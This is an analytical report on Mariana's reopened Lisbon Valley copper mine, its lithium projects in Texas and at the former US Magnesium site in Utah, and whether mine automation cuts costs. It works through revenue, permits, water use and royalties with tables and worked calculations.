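Caldwell expects to spend roughly $1 billion on capital and operating costs at the site over ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. That averages $100 million a year, nearly three times the $35 million that 2,500 tonnes of copper would bring in at $14,000 a tonne. At that price, Mariana would need outside money until it sold about 7,100 tonnes a year, enough to cover the average.

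At 50,000 tonnes, annual revenue would reach $700 million, which makes $1 billion over ten years seem cheap, perhaps unrealistically so. If output rises steadily to 50,000 tonnes in 2030 and stays there until the end of 2035, the site would refine about 380,000 tonnes over the decade. The $1 billion would then cover only about $2,600 per tonne of copper, including construction. If all of that copper came from rock like Lone Wolf's, Mariana would have a little over $1 per tonne of rock to pay for drilling, blasting, hauling, leaching, refining and the new equipment.

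Scrap would not solve this problem. The 380,000 tonnes would be about 100,000 tonnes more than all the recoverable copper in the previous owner's estimates. If Mariana bought the extra copper as scrap at 10% below the metal's price, the scrap alone would cost about $1.3 billion. The $1 billion must therefore exclude some costs or be based on lower output over the decade. It could also be a minimum, since Roberts and FOX 13 News both give the figure as $1 billion or more.

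Much also depends on the copper price. The table below compares a total cost of $9,000 a tonne with one a third lower, $6,000, assuming all the copper comes from ore. The higher cost is a guess based on the copper price when mining stopped in 2024. Neither figure comes from Mariana.

| Copper price per tonne | Revenue at 2,500 tonnes | Revenue at 50,000 tonnes | Surplus at 50,000 tonnes if costs are $9,000 | Surplus at 50,000 tonnes if costs are $6,000 |
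|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | $35 million | $700 million | $250 million | $400 million |
| $10,000 | $25 million | $500 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $7,000 | $17.5 million | $350 million | –$100 million | $50 million |

If the price fell from $14,000 to $10,000, revenue would drop by 29%, but the surplus at the higher cost would drop by 80%. Cutting costs by a third would keep the mine profitable at $7,000. This is the best financial argument for Mariana's approach, provided its software can cut costs that much. At the reopening, speakers claimed that automation and Mariana's software could cut mining costs by 50% and refining costs by 30%, but Roberts notes that these figures have no reference points.

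Scrap would get cheaper if the copper price fell, which would limit the damage to Mariana's margin. If Mariana bought scrap at a 10% discount to the copper price, it would have $1,400 a tonne for processing and profit when copper sold for $14,000, and $1,000 when it sold for $10,000. But that margin is small at either price, so $700 million of revenue would mean much less profit if most of the copper came from scrap.

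### Permits for a larger mine

About two-thirds of the land is federal, so the expansion needed approval from the Bureau of Land Management, which granted it on 16 October 2025, before Mariana completed the purchase. The approval covers new open-pit mining and in-situ recovery. The bureau's *BLM approves Lisbon Valley Copper Mine expansion in Utah* estimates that the new mining would recover more than half a billion pounds of copper. That is at least 227,000 tonnes, or about four and a half years of production at Mariana's target rate.

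According to the announcement, the expansion needs separate approvals from the EPA and Utah. In April 2023, Lisbon Valley Mining Company said it was still trying to modify several state permits for Lone Wolf, including those for mining, air pollution and groundwater discharges, and was also seeking a county permit. Mariana has not published the current status of each permit. Mining much faster than the previous owner planned might require further changes, because regulators normally consider an operation's size when they assess its dust and water use.

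Mariana therefore has permission to run the existing mine and federal approval for a larger one. This is an advantage over starting at an undeveloped site, but some of what the company must build to reach the target may still need further review.

### Dissolving copper underground

The most controversial part of the approved expansion is in-situ recovery. The operator would drill wells into copper-bearing sandstone and pump in groundwater mixed with dilute sulphuric acid and oxygen. Four to six production wells around each injection well would draw the copper-rich liquid to the surface, and a pipeline would carry it to the existing refinery. This method avoids pits, trucks and waste rock, but the previous owner expected to recover only a little over half of the copper.

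The sandstone is part of the Burro Canyon aquifer, which is clean enough to qualify legally as an underground source of drinking water. Injecting mining fluid into such an aquifer requires an EPA exemption. Utah issued its own permit in July 2022 and asked the EPA to exempt the part of the aquifer beneath the whole project. In April 2024, the EPA replied that the company had not shown that two of the three deposits, Lone Wolf and Flying Diamond, contained commercially producible ore under its rules. Utah then limited the request to the third deposit, GTO, and the EPA approved an exemption of about 150 acres in October 2025.

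The smaller exemption will add little copper toward Mariana's target. The previous owner expected in-situ recovery at GTO to produce about 20,000 tonnes over roughly ten years, an average of about 2,000 tonnes a year, or 4% of the target. Lone Wolf's in-situ deposit could supply five times as much, but Mariana would need another exemption and would have to show that the ore there is commercially producible.

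David Roccaforte, who co-owns a bed and breakfast about four miles from the mine, feared that the expansion could contaminate private wells. He and his neighbours say they use the wells for drinking water and ranching, and that the wells connect to the Burro Canyon aquifer. They asked the EPA to reject the exemption, according to E&E News' *Trump’s mining frenzy drives water fears in Utah*.

The EPA disagreed about the connection, finding that the nearest active well was about 2.7 miles from the exempted area and probably drew from a different aquifer. The GTO ore lies in a block of rock that has dropped between faults, with layers of less permeable rock above and below it. The EPA expects these barriers to help contain the acid. The sandstone also contains calcite, which would help limit a leak by neutralising acid but would also mean buying more acid.

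The EPA acknowledges some uncertainty about the natural barriers, so Utah's permit requires other protections. The operator must control the pumping to keep the liquid flowing inwards. A ring of monitoring wells, 300 feet from the ore and 300 feet apart, should detect any liquid that escapes. The EPA calculates that liquid could travel up to 35 feet beyond the ring before a well detected it. The boundary of the exempted area is 69 feet beyond the ring in most places, so the operator should have time to respond. This protection depends on placing the wells correctly, which is difficult in heavily faulted ground, and on the operator acting quickly.

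Mariana has not ruled out in-situ recovery. In a Times-Independent story republished by The Salt Lake Tribune, Caldwell said that the technique can be effective if "done intelligently", and that the company would not use any method irresponsibly. He said the current focus was open-pit mining and refining. The approved area would add so little copper that Mariana could postpone in-situ recovery there with little effect on whether it reaches its target.

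### Water in a dry valley

Residents are also worried about how much water the mine will use. Scott Stevenson, who runs the same bed and breakfast, told FOX 13 News that he supports copper mining and jobs but that the valley has little water. He said state officials had brushed off his concerns about water quantity and quality.

The mine needs water to control dust and to leach copper. It recycles its leaching solution but still has to replace the water that evaporates or stays in the ore. Evaporation at the expansion site exceeds rainfall by about 62 inches (1.6 metres) a year, according to Lisbon Valley Mining Company. A larger mine would have more roads to spray and more wet ore on its leach pads.

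Caldwell says Mariana is working to reduce the operation's water intensity, the amount of water it uses per tonne of copper. But if Mariana halved that figure while increasing output twentyfold, total water use would still rise tenfold. Scrap would reduce the increase because it needs no haul roads or leach pads. Mariana has not published its current water use or a limit on future use, so residents cannot tell how much water the expansion would take from the valley.

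## Can Mariana produce lithium without a conventional mine?

Neither of Mariana's lithium projects needs a new pit. Lithium One, in Joaquin, East Texas, would take lithium from water that gas wells already bring to the surface. The other project would start with waste that the previous operator left at a closed magnesium plant beside the Great Salt Lake. Utah chose Mariana in November 2026 to redevelop the plant. Mariana doesn't expect commercial production at either site before 2027.

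### How direct lithium extraction works

A typical plant for direct lithium extraction (DLE), which takes lithium from brine without evaporation ponds, works in five steps:

1. Pretreatment takes out oil, grit, dissolved gases and metals such as iron, which would clog or damage the later equipment.
2. The brine flows past a material that captures lithium and very little else.
3. Operators rinse that material with water or dilute acid, which releases the lithium into a weak but much cleaner solution.
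4. Further treatment removes leftover calcium, magnesium and boron, and membranes or evaporators concentrate the solution.
5. A chemical reaction turns the dissolved lithium into a solid salt that the plant can sell.

If the solution contains lithium chloride, the last step usually involves adding sodium carbonate:

2LiCl + Na₂CO₃ → Li₂CO₃ + 2NaCl

Lithium carbonate dissolves less readily in hot water than in cold, so plants heat the mixture to make more of the carbonate settle out. They then filter, wash and dry the solid. The spent brine goes back underground.

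The lithium company EnergyX keeps brine above ground for less than 24 hours at a DLE test plant in Texarkana, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. A DLE plant should therefore suit PlantOS, Mariana's refinery software, better than a copper heap does, because the software could detect the effect of a change within hours.

The main types of DLE differ in how they capture and release the lithium.

| Type | How it captures lithium | How it releases lithium | Main drawback |
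|---|---|---|---|
| Adsorption | Lithium chloride slips between layers of an aluminium compound | Rinsing with water | Uses a lot of fairly clean water |
| Ion exchange | Lithium ions swap places with hydrogen ions in a metal oxide | Rinsing with acid | Uses acid and alkali, and the acid gradually wears out the material |
| Solvent extraction | An organic liquid binds lithium, much as in copper refining | Mixing with acid or water | Some of the solvent escapes into the brine |
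| Membranes | Pressure or an electric field drives lithium through a selective barrier | Lithium collects on the other side | Oil and mineral scale block the barrier |

Lilac Solutions, which plans a lithium plant on the Great Salt Lake, uses ceramic beads that bond with lithium ions, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. Lilac has collected more than 80 brines from around the world to test its process, and its vice president of engineering told KSL that "they're all a little different". A process that works on one brine may need redesigning for another.

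Mariana and its partner did not say which type of direct lithium extraction (DLE) the plant would use when they announced Lithium One. The type will affect how much fresh water and acid the plant needs and how often Mariana has to replace the material that captures the lithium.

### Why produced water is difficult

Produced water is cheap to obtain because gas companies have to dispose of it anyway. But it contains oil droplets and chemicals that drillers and well operators added. Oil can coat a sorbent and stop lithium from reaching it, so pretreatment matters more than it does with brine from a purpose-drilled well.

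The water also contains far more of other salts than of lithium. Suppose, for illustration, that a litre contains 150 mg of lithium and 60,000 mg of sodium. If the capture step takes 90% of the lithium and only 1% of the sodium, the solution it produces contains 135 mg of lithium and 600 mg of sodium. The step would have to keep out 99.8% of the sodium for the solution to contain roughly equal amounts of each. Calcium and magnesium cause more trouble at the end because, like lithium, they form solids when the plant adds sodium carbonate.

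At these concentrations, the plant has to process a lot of water for each tonne of product. A tonne of lithium carbonate contains about 188 kg of lithium. At 150 mg of lithium per litre and 90% recovery, producing a tonne of lithium carbonate takes about 1.4 million litres of water.

The supply can also change from month to month. Shale gas wells produce most of their water early, so a steady flow depends on continued drilling. Newly fractured wells first return some of the water that crews pumped into them, which usually contains less lithium than the water already in the rock. A drilling boom could increase the flow but temporarily dilute the lithium. Mariana has to accept the water that gas companies send, whereas an ordinary lithium producer can choose where to drill for the best brine.

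### Lithium One and its partner

Mariana is paying for Lithium One and will design, build and operate it. Its partner, Select Water Solutions, moves and disposes of water for oil and gas producers. Select Water Solutions (2025) announced in October 2025 that the two companies had broken ground in Joaquin, Texas, in the Haynesville shale, a gas field that extends into Louisiana. The plant is designed to produce up to 3,000 tonnes of high-purity lithium salts a year.

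Select already collects more than 70,000 barrels of water a day at the site and can supply almost twice as much from its wider network. As in Utah, someone else has already paid for much of the infrastructure, so Mariana does not need to drill brine wells or build a collection system. The existing disposal wells can also take the water after Mariana removes the lithium.

Select will receive a royalty in return. Select Water Solutions (2025) told analysts in November 2025 that it expected about $2.5 million a year from early 2027, rising to $5 million once the plant reached full efficiency and capacity. At 3,000 tonnes a year, $5 million is about $1,670 per tonne, which would be 8% of revenue at an assumed lithium price of $20,000 a tonne and 17% at $10,000.

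Select based its forecast on fixed-price contracts, which it expected but did not describe in detail. If lithium buyers agree to fixed prices, Mariana will be protected if the market falls but won't benefit if it rises. If only Select's royalty is fixed, Mariana will bear the whole loss when lithium gets cheaper.

The cost of the plant is not public, but EnergyX's Great Salt Lake project allows a rough comparison. EnergyX plans to invest more than $400 million to produce 10,000 tonnes a year at first and later about 20,000, according to wallstreet-online's *Milliardenwette auf Lithium*, a German article based on Reuters reporting. That is $20,000 to $40,000 per tonne of annual capacity, depending on whether the investment covers both phases. At that rate, Lithium One would cost $60 million to $120 million. Small plants usually cost more per tonne, but Mariana saves money by using Select's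 pipelines and disposal wells.

The plant could create up to 50 permanent jobs, according to *Commissioner Wayne Christian Celebrates Lithium Facility Groundbreaking to Revitalize East Texas Economy* (2025), from the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry. Fifty workers producing 3,000 tonnes would make 60 tonnes each. Lilac expects about 65 permanent workers to produce 5,000 tonnes, or 77 tonnes each. Larger plants tend to need fewer workers per tonne, and Mariana may hire fewer than 50 people, but these figures provide no evidence that its software will let it run a lithium plant with unusually few people.

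### Is the plant on schedule?

Site preparation began in July 2025, three months before the groundbreaking ceremony. Mariana scheduled construction through December 2026 and commercial production for the first half of 2027, about 18 to 23 months after site preparation began.

Select's 2026 results show no sign of a delay and little evidence of progress. In February, management said on Select Water Solutions' *WTTR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it still expected its first lithium royalties by early 2027. In August, Select Water Solutions (2026) announced a new agreement to extract iodine from its water but gave no update on Joaquin. In November, chief executive John Schmitz did not mention lithium in his summary of the third-quarter results (Select Water Solutions, 2026).

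This silence means little, because Select could easily leave out good or bad news about such a small source of income. A royalty of $5 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual sales, based on its third-quarter revenue of $412 million.

### Does the water contain enough lithium?

The required concentration follows from the planned output and the volume of water:

concentration = lithium in the product ÷ (volume of water × recovery)

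A barrel holds about 159 litres, so 70,000 barrels a day is about 4.1 billion litres a year. A tonne of lithium carbonate contains 188 kg of lithium, so 3,000 tonnes would contain about 564 tonnes. If the plant recovered all the lithium in the water, the water would need to contain 139 mg of lithium per litre. The table shows how the required concentration changes with the amount of water and the share of lithium that the plant recovers.

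| Water processed each day | 100% recovery | 90% recovery | 80% recovery | 70% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 barrels | 139 mg/l | 154 mg/l | 173 mg/l | 198 mg/l |
| 100,000 barrels | 97 mg/l | 108 mg/l | 121 mg/l | 139 mg/l |
| 140,000 barrels | 69 mg/l | 77 mg/l | 87 mg/l | 99 mg/l |

These figures assume that the plant never stops. If it ran 90% of the time, processing 70,000 barrels a day at 90% recovery, it would need 171 mg of lithium per litre instead of 154.

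The required lithium concentration also depends on the final product, which the companies described only as "lithium salts". Lithium chloride and the usual commercial form of lithium hydroxide contain less lithium per tonne than lithium carbonate. Producing 3,000 tonnes of either would require a concentration of only about 135 mg per litre at 90% recovery. That output would equal only about 2,600 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent, the unit the industry uses to compare production.

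Seawater contains about 0.2 mg of lithium per litre, while the brine under Chile's Atacama salt flat, one of the world's best sources, contains well over 1,000 mg. Lithium One needs water with a concentration between these extremes. Select says it has tested the water across its whole network for minerals, so it presumably knows the concentration at Joaquin, but the companies left it out of their announcement. Without that measurement, outsiders cannot confirm that 3,000 tonnes a year is achievable.

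Much of the excitement about lithium in East Texas concerns the Smackover Formation, a deep layer of salty rock that stretches from Texas to Florida. Companies there plan to drill wells specifically for the brine. An ExxonMobil manager told The Texas Tribune that the formation's lithium concentration was "spectacular". Mariana's water comes from Haynesville gas wells instead, so good results from the Smackover do not show that Lithium One has enough lithium.

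Select mentioned 70,000 barrels a day as a near-term goal and expected the royalty to double later. If the royalty is proportional to output, the plant would start at about 1,500 tonnes a year, half its full output. It might begin with all 70,000 barrels and double its output later by drawing on the rest of the network. In that case, the water would need to contain about 77 mg of lithium per litre at 90% recovery. Or the plant might start with less water or lower recovery and still need 154 mg per litre to reach full output from 70,000 barrels.

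Mariana could meet its target with weaker brine by using more of the network's water, but the plant would need larger tanks and pumps, more pretreatment and probably more sorbent for the same amount of lithium. If the water contained only 50 mg of lithium per litre, 70,000 barrels a day at 90% recovery would yield less than 1,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year.

The volume of water may at least be increasing. Select Water Solutions (2026) said on an August 2026 call that the number of drilling rigs in the Haynesville had doubled.

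### What "GWh-scale" means

When the companies broke ground, Caldwell said Mariana was committed to bringing "GWh-scale lithium production capacity" to the United States. Caldwell was measuring the lithium by how much energy batteries made with it could store. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours.

A common rule of thumb is that each kilowatt-hour of battery capacity needs about 0.6 to 0.9 kg of lithium carbonate, depending on the battery's chemistry and how much the manufacturer wastes. At that rate, 3,000 tonnes a year would supply 3.3 to 5 GWh of batteries, enough for about 44,000 to 67,000 electric cars with 75 kWh batteries.

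So "GWh-scale" is accurate, but it is a low threshold. Any plant that produces more than about 900 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year meets it, and a single large battery factory can make tens of gigawatt-hours of batteries a year.

At an assumed $20,000 a tonne, Lithium One's full output would bring in $60 million a year, compared with roughly $35 million for the Utah copper mine's previous output at August's prices. Mariana could become mainly a lithium business for a while if the Texas plant reaches full output before the copper mine grows.

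### Which project is first?

Select called Lithium One the first commercial plant in Texas for extracting lithium from produced water. The Railroad Commission also called it the state's first, but didn't use the word "commercial". It may have been the first to break ground, but at least two other companies could start selling lithium before it does.

Element3, a Texas company, extracts lithium from oilfield wastewater in the Permian Basin, in West Texas and New Mexico. Kantor (2026), in *New Lithium Operation Opens In America For The First Time*, reports that the company licensed seven inventions from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2024 and reached an important milestone in February 2026 through a US Energy Department research programme. By October, Kantor was describing it as a working operation. If Element3 is already selling lithium, Mariana cannot be the first to produce it commercially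 from Texas wastewater. However, the February milestone was technical and does not by itself show that commercial production had begun.

The article also calls Element3's project the first new lithium-producing operation in the United States since the 1960s. This is probably wrong, because US Magnesium, the previous owner of the Utah site Mariana is taking over, had its own lithium carbonate business. Wells Fargo mentioned that business in a bankruptcy filing that Utah Public Radio (2026) quotes.

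The other rival, LibertyStream, is also a partner of Select. Its first plant, in Howard County, West Texas, would produce up to 1,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year, according to O'Melveny (2026), the law firm that advised it. LibertyStream planned to start preparing the site in March 2026 and commission the plant by the end of December. A second plant of the same size would follow by June 2027.

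That schedule is a useful comparison for Mariana's claim that its software speeds up construction. Without MarianaOS, LibertyStream planned to take about ten months from site preparation to commissioning, while Mariana allowed about 18 months from site preparation to the end of construction. However, Lithium One would be three times as large, and planned schedules don't show how long construction will actually take.

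Part of the difference may come from pretreatment. Select will treat the water before it reaches LibertyStream, which it says removes a major step and reduces construction and operating costs. For Lithium One, Select promised to help "source, transport, and manage" the water and offered its treatment expertise, but did not say which company would do the pretreatment.

### Who owns the lithium in Texas?

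Texas has rules for operating brine wells but has not settled who owns the lithium in every kind of brine. In 2023, the legislature gave the Railroad Commission authority over brine mining. The commission's main brine mining rule, Section 3.82, took effect in February 2025, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins' *Brine Time*. That winter, another law firm, Baker Botts, said Texas lacked a clear and comprehensive legal framework for direct lithium extraction (DLE).

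Ownership of the brine depends partly on why a company brought it to the surface. Brine that comes up as a by-product of oil and gas belongs to the company operating the well, EnergyX vice president Chris Alex said in *East Texas sits on a goldmine of lithium. Questions loom about regulation* (Huff, 2026). If a company pumps brine specifically for its lithium, he said, state law does not clearly establish who owns the mineral rights.

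Mariana is in the safer position under that distinction because its water is a by-product. In June 2025, the Texas Supreme Court ruled in *Cactus Water Services v. COG Operating* that produced water generally belongs to the oil and gas producer, unless the producer and the landowner agreed otherwise in their contract. But the dispute was over the water, not the lithium in it. A landowner who leased only oil and gas rights might argue that the lease didn't include the lithium, or that Mariana or the gas company owes a royalty on it.

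Some of the water may come from Louisiana. Schmitz said on the August call that Select's pipeline runs from DeSoto Parish into Joaquin. Louisiana law might therefore determine who owns the lithium in that water, even though Mariana would extract it in Texas.

Reinjection is a bigger problem for the Smackover projects than for Mariana. Bruce Cutright, who runs the lithium developer GeoFrame, told Huff that companies must return brine to the formation it came from, which will gradually dilute the lithium they are pumping. He wants the commission to consider other places for the spent brine. Mariana has no brine wells of its own to dilute, and Select already disposes of the water.

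Companies and landowners also want clearer rules on property taxes and royalties. Texas leaves them to negotiate royalties in their leases. Researchers at the University of Texas planned to give lawmakers their findings by the end of 2026, before the 2027 legislative session. One of the researchers, the geologist Brent Elliott, thinks public concern about data centres may have made lithium a lower priority. Many people in the industry want Texas to copy Arkansas, which already had rules for extracting bromine from brine.

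Neil Carman, a volunteer with the Sierra Club, an environmental group, is more worried about leaks. He told Huff that a failure at a DLE plant could contaminate underground drinking water, and that Texas has a poor record of cleaning up such spills. He wants the state to require regular reports and a detailed emergency plan. Lithium One adds less risk than a project with its own wells, since Select was already moving this water through pipelines and injecting it underground. But the plant adds tanks, pipes and chemicals that could leak.

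### The old magnesium plant in Utah

US Magnesium spent decades extracting minerals from lake water in evaporation ponds on the southwestern shore of the Great Salt Lake. The company stopped producing minerals about five years ago after equipment failures and filed for bankruptcy in 2025, KSL reports. State officials said it was still taking 50,000 to 80,000 acre-feet (about 60 to 100 million cubic metres) of water a year from the lake after production stopped.

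The site is also badly polluted. The EPA has placed it in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up the country's most contaminated land. One study attributed up to a quarter of northern Utah's air pollution to US Magnesium, according to FOX 13 News, which reported that the company disputed this. The state had warned in court that acid from a waste pond could reach the lake.

In January 2026, Utah outbid a company with ties to US Magnesium's main owner and agreed to pay about $30 million. The purchase included water rights of nearly 145,000 acre-feet, or about 180 million cubic metres, a year. State officials saw the water as the most valuable part of the deal because the lake has been shrinking. Wells Fargo objected that the sale would completely shut down the magnesium and lithium businesses and permanently eliminate jobs. Utah then looked for a company to restart production with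 less water.

### What Utah asked for

The state set out its terms in August in the Utah Division of Forestry, Fire and State Lands' *Competitive Lease Offering (CLO)* (2026). Companies had five weeks to submit a proposal of no more than 20 pages. The offering covered about 4,500 acres with existing rail, power and gas connections. Its main conditions were:

- The operator must help pay for or carry out the Superfund clean-up, and must provide a financial guarantee before it starts work.
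- The state would not lease its water rights as part of the deal, but might do so later if the operator could show that it would protect the lake.
- The state preferred methods that do not evaporate lake water, such as DLE.
- The operator must make a finished lithium product and could not simply sell the lithium-bearing waste.
- The operator would pay rent and mineral royalties, and the state might favour a company that also offered a share of its profits.

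Utah announced in November that it had chosen Mariana. Caldwell described the plan as a phased restart of lithium and magnesium production that would save water and avoid the site's past air and wastewater emissions. The two sides were then still negotiating details, including clean-up milestones. In early December, FOX 13 News reported that the state was entering into a lease with Mariana.

### Lithium from old waste

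Mariana would first extract minerals from piles of soil and debris on the site and later expand to nearby ponds. Parker Kasmer, its vice president of government relations, told FOX 13 News that there would be no extraction from the Great Salt Lake "for at least 15 years". The company aims for net zero water use and hopes to begin producing lithium by 2028.

The best-known lithium source on the site is the pile of smut, the sludge that collects in the cells where a magnesium plant uses electricity to separate the metal from molten salt. Lake brine contains some lithium, which builds up in this sludge. Mariana would have to dig up the pile and dissolve the lithium before purifying it, so the early work would be more like reprocessing mine waste than pumping brine. DLE might still help separate the lithium from the other dissolved salts, but Mariana has not published its process.

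Reusing the waste would avoid drilling and blasting, and removing it could form part of the clean-up. However, the state says only that the pile "may contain high concentrations of lithium", and its offering document does not guarantee the amount or quality.

The other problem is that several of US Magnesium's secured creditors, lenders whose loans are backed by specific assets, dispute the state's claim to the pile. According to the offering document, the dispute could end up in court. If the creditors won, Mariana might have to buy the material from them or start with a poorer source. A long court case could also delay production beyond 2028.

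### Could royalties pay for the clean-up?

State officials expect the clean-up to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Governor Spencer Cox said revenue from the site could pay for it instead of taxpayers. Ben Stireman, deputy commissioner of Utah's Department of Natural Resources, said royalties could exceed that cost and help fund the lake's restoration.

Mariana would have to sell a lot of lithium to generate $300 million in royalties. Royalties on lithium in Utah range from 2.5% to 25%, according to EnergyX's chief executive, Teague Egan, who called them absurdly high. The table shows how much lithium carbonate Mariana would have to sell, assuming a price of $20,000 a tonne. Neither Mariana nor the state has given a production target, so the last two columns use the planned output of Lithium One and the first phase of EnergyX's lake project.

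| Royalty rate | Royalty per tonne | Lithium carbonate needed | Years at 3,000 tonnes a year | Years at 10,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $500 | 600,000 tonnes | 200 | 60 |
| 10% | $2,000 | 150,000 tonnes | 50 | 15 |
| 25% | $5,000 | 60,000 tonnes | 20 | 6 |

Egan expects about $600 million a year from 20,000 tonnes, which works out to $30,000 a tonne. That price would cut all of these times by a third. Magnesium royalties, rent and any share of the profits would bring in more. Lithium royalties alone look unlikely to cover the cost quickly unless Mariana builds a much larger plant than the one in Texas or pays close to the top rate.

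Mariana's promise to leave the lake alone makes this harder. The 150,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate needed at a 10% royalty would contain about 28,000 tonnes of lithium. If Mariana kept its promise for those 15 years, all of that lithium would have to come from the waste piles and ponds. Compass Minerals and EnergyX estimate that the lake contains more than 2.4 million tonnes. The state might have to choose between waiting longer for the money and letting Mariana use lake brine sooner.

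The financial guarantee could protect taxpayers better than royalties, because Mariana has to provide it before operations begin, whether or not it sells lithium. How much protection it offers depends on the amount, which the EPA must approve. Stireman argues that the state would benefit even if Mariana failed, because it already controls the land and water. That is true of the water, but the state would then have to find another way to pay for the clean-up.

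Mariana is also taking a legal risk. Under the federal Superfund law, the current operator of a site can be liable for pollution that earlier owners caused. The offering document says Utah cannot limit that liability and can only promise its best efforts to coordinate with the EPA. A bill for hundreds of millions of dollars could be as large as all the money Mariana had raised by August. The company could reduce the risk by putting the project in a separate subsidiary and reaching an agreement with the EPA before starting work.

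### What environmental groups think

Lynn de Freitas, who leads Friends of Great Salt Lake, supported the state's purchase in January. She called it "a great relief" and said the water rights were important for the lake, but warned that the clean-up would take time and money. She made these comments ten months before Utah chose Mariana, so they don't show support for its plan.

Ben Abbott, an ecologist who runs the conservation group Grow the Flow, thinks DLE could help the lake if it replaced evaporation ponds. He told KSL that this could save tens of thousands of acre-feet of water, perhaps a couple of hundred thousand. He said that the technology was proven but nobody had yet scaled it up in the United States, and that it would always have some environmental impact. Abbott was discussing Lilac's project, which would return brine to the lake after removing the lithium.

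Mariana's plan avoids that concern as long as it stays out of the lake. Its main environmental risks would come from disturbing contaminated waste, which could release dust or let pollutants into the groundwater. It will also need some water to dissolve the lithium, and Mariana has not explained where that water would come from or how it would reach net zero.

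## Does automation make mines cheaper and safer, and what happens to the jobs?

Mariana's targets are to cut mining costs by 50% and refining costs by 30%. Automated mines elsewhere have reported smaller gains, usually after making several other changes too. The evidence that automation makes mines safer is stronger than the evidence that it makes them cheaper. The effect on jobs depends largely on whether the mine would have stayed shut without the software.

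### Where the 50% and 30% come from

Press reports of the April 2026 reopening gave the same figures but differed on whether the savings were already happening. Deseret News (2026), a Salt Lake City newspaper, wrote that Mariana "is reducing" its costs by these amounts, while Roberts wrote that the technology "could cut" them. Caldwell, more careful than the newspaper or the speakers at the ceremony, told Forbes that Mariana saw "the potential for" a 30% reduction in refining costs and 40% to 50% in mining costs. Mining had resumed only that month, so there were no results to report.

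The lack of reference points that Roberts noted matters. Mariana has not said whether it is comparing itself with the previous owner, with an average mine, or with what this mine would cost if people drove the trucks. It also has not said whether the cost is per tonne of rock or per tonne of copper. The cost per tonne of copper falls whenever crews reach richer ore, regardless of the software.

### Results at other automated mines

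Caldwell's main example is Garpenberg, an underground zinc, lead and silver mine in central Sweden. He writes that over 13 years of automation and remote control, its owner, Boliden, greatly increased productivity and equipment use and greatly reduced diesel consumption and injuries. Andreas Boquist, who supervises the mine's automation team, told Sandvik (2023), which supplies the system, that automation usually handles 80% to 100% of the ore.

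Nobody can tell from before-and-after figures how much of Garpenberg's improvement came from automation, because Boliden also rebuilt much of the mine. In 2011 it decided to invest SEK 3.9 billion, then about $580 million, in a programme that covered fixed installations and machinery as well as remote control, according to Boliden. Mining Weekly's *Garpenberg mine, Sweden* reports that a major deposit discovered in the late 1990s had saved the mine from closure, and that Boliden expanded the mine in 2014 and again in 2020. A haulage contractor also brought in trucks that carry 42 tonnes instead of 28, Mining & Construction reports. That change alone lets a driver move 50% more ore per trip.

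Boliden's Aitik mine in northern Sweden is more like Copper One, because it is an open pit with less than 0.3% copper in the rock. ABB's *Productivity gains at Arctic copper mine* reports that a three-year modernisation doubled the mine's capacity with 10% more employees, which works out to 82% more capacity per employee. But ABB sold Boliden some of the equipment, and the modernisation cost $790 million, more than Mariana could afford with the Series B.

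The most useful cost figure comes from the Pilbara, an iron-ore region in Western Australia where mining companies run driverless drills, trucks and trains. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (Leung, Hill and Melkumyan, 2023) cites a report for an intergovernmental forum on mining. The report found that the mining company Rio Tinto's operating costs had fallen 13% since it adopted driverless trucks, and that the driverless fleet outperformed the manned one by 14% on average. The 13% is a change over time, so it may include the effects of fuel prices, new pits or ordinary cost-cutting, whereas the 14% compares the two kinds of fleet. Leung and colleagues are university researchers, but they did not measure these figures themselves, and they drew on a decade-long research partnership with the industry.

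Bagdad, Freeport-McMoRan's copper mine in Arizona, is the best American example of how much work it takes to switch to driverless trucks. The company announced the conversion in July 2023 and had all 33 trucks running by August 2025, according to Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Fleet Conversion Fully Implemented* (2025). It had to build a new command centre, upgrade its communications networks, widen roads and set up a separate zone for the trucks. Road problems and heavy rain caused early trouble. By the second quarter of 2026, Freeport-McMoRan's *BAGDAD CONNECTS* (2026), a community newsletter, described performance as "more in-line with expectations". The fleet had moved more than 50 million tons by May, according to Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026). None of the three updates gives a cost per ton.

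Measured results from Chinese open pits are harder to find, even though some fleets there are large. *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (2024) argues, plausibly, that trucks with lidar, radar and infrared cameras could work around the clock and so move more material, but this argument is about the trucks' potential rather than their measured output.

### How much could removing the drivers save?

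Bagdad's staffing allows a rough estimate. Freeport-McMoRan found new roles for 217 haul-truck drivers there, and the site later had about 1,070 employees, so drivers had held about a fifth of the jobs. The 1,070 includes people who process the ore. If half the employees worked in the mine itself, drivers would have made up about 40% of the mining staff.

The saving also depends on the share of mining costs spent on wages. Mariana has not published this figure, so the table shows the saving for three possible values. It assumes that drivers earn the average wage and that the driverless system costs nothing, which overstates the saving.

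| Wages as a share of mining cost | Saving if drivers earn 20% of wages | Saving if drivers earn 40% of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 12% |
| 40% | 8% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |

Driverless trucks can also move more rock, because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. Rio Tinto's moved 14% more. If a mine saved 16% by removing the drivers and then matched that increase without spending anything extra, its cost per tonne would fall by 26%. The actual saving would be smaller, since moving more rock uses more fuel and explosives.

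A cut of 40% or more is possible if the starting point is bad enough. Realtid's *Här byggs världens första gruva med AI och robotar*, a Swedish article based on the Forbes report, says a shortage of truck drivers was a decisive factor in the Utah shutdown. A mine without enough drivers still has to pay for its idle trucks, its managers and its maintenance workshop. Suppose these fixed costs were half the total, and drivers' wages were another 16%. If driverless trucks let the mine double its output with the same equipment, the cost per tonne would fall by 41%:

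new cost = 50 ÷ 2 + (50 − 16) = 59, compared with 100 before

Hiring enough drivers to double the output would have cut the cost by 25%. Automation can be credited with the full 41% cut only if Mariana could not have found those drivers. James Gill, Mariana's process operations manager, told Deseret News that the technology would allow the company to double its copper output, so Mariana may be planning a similar expansion.

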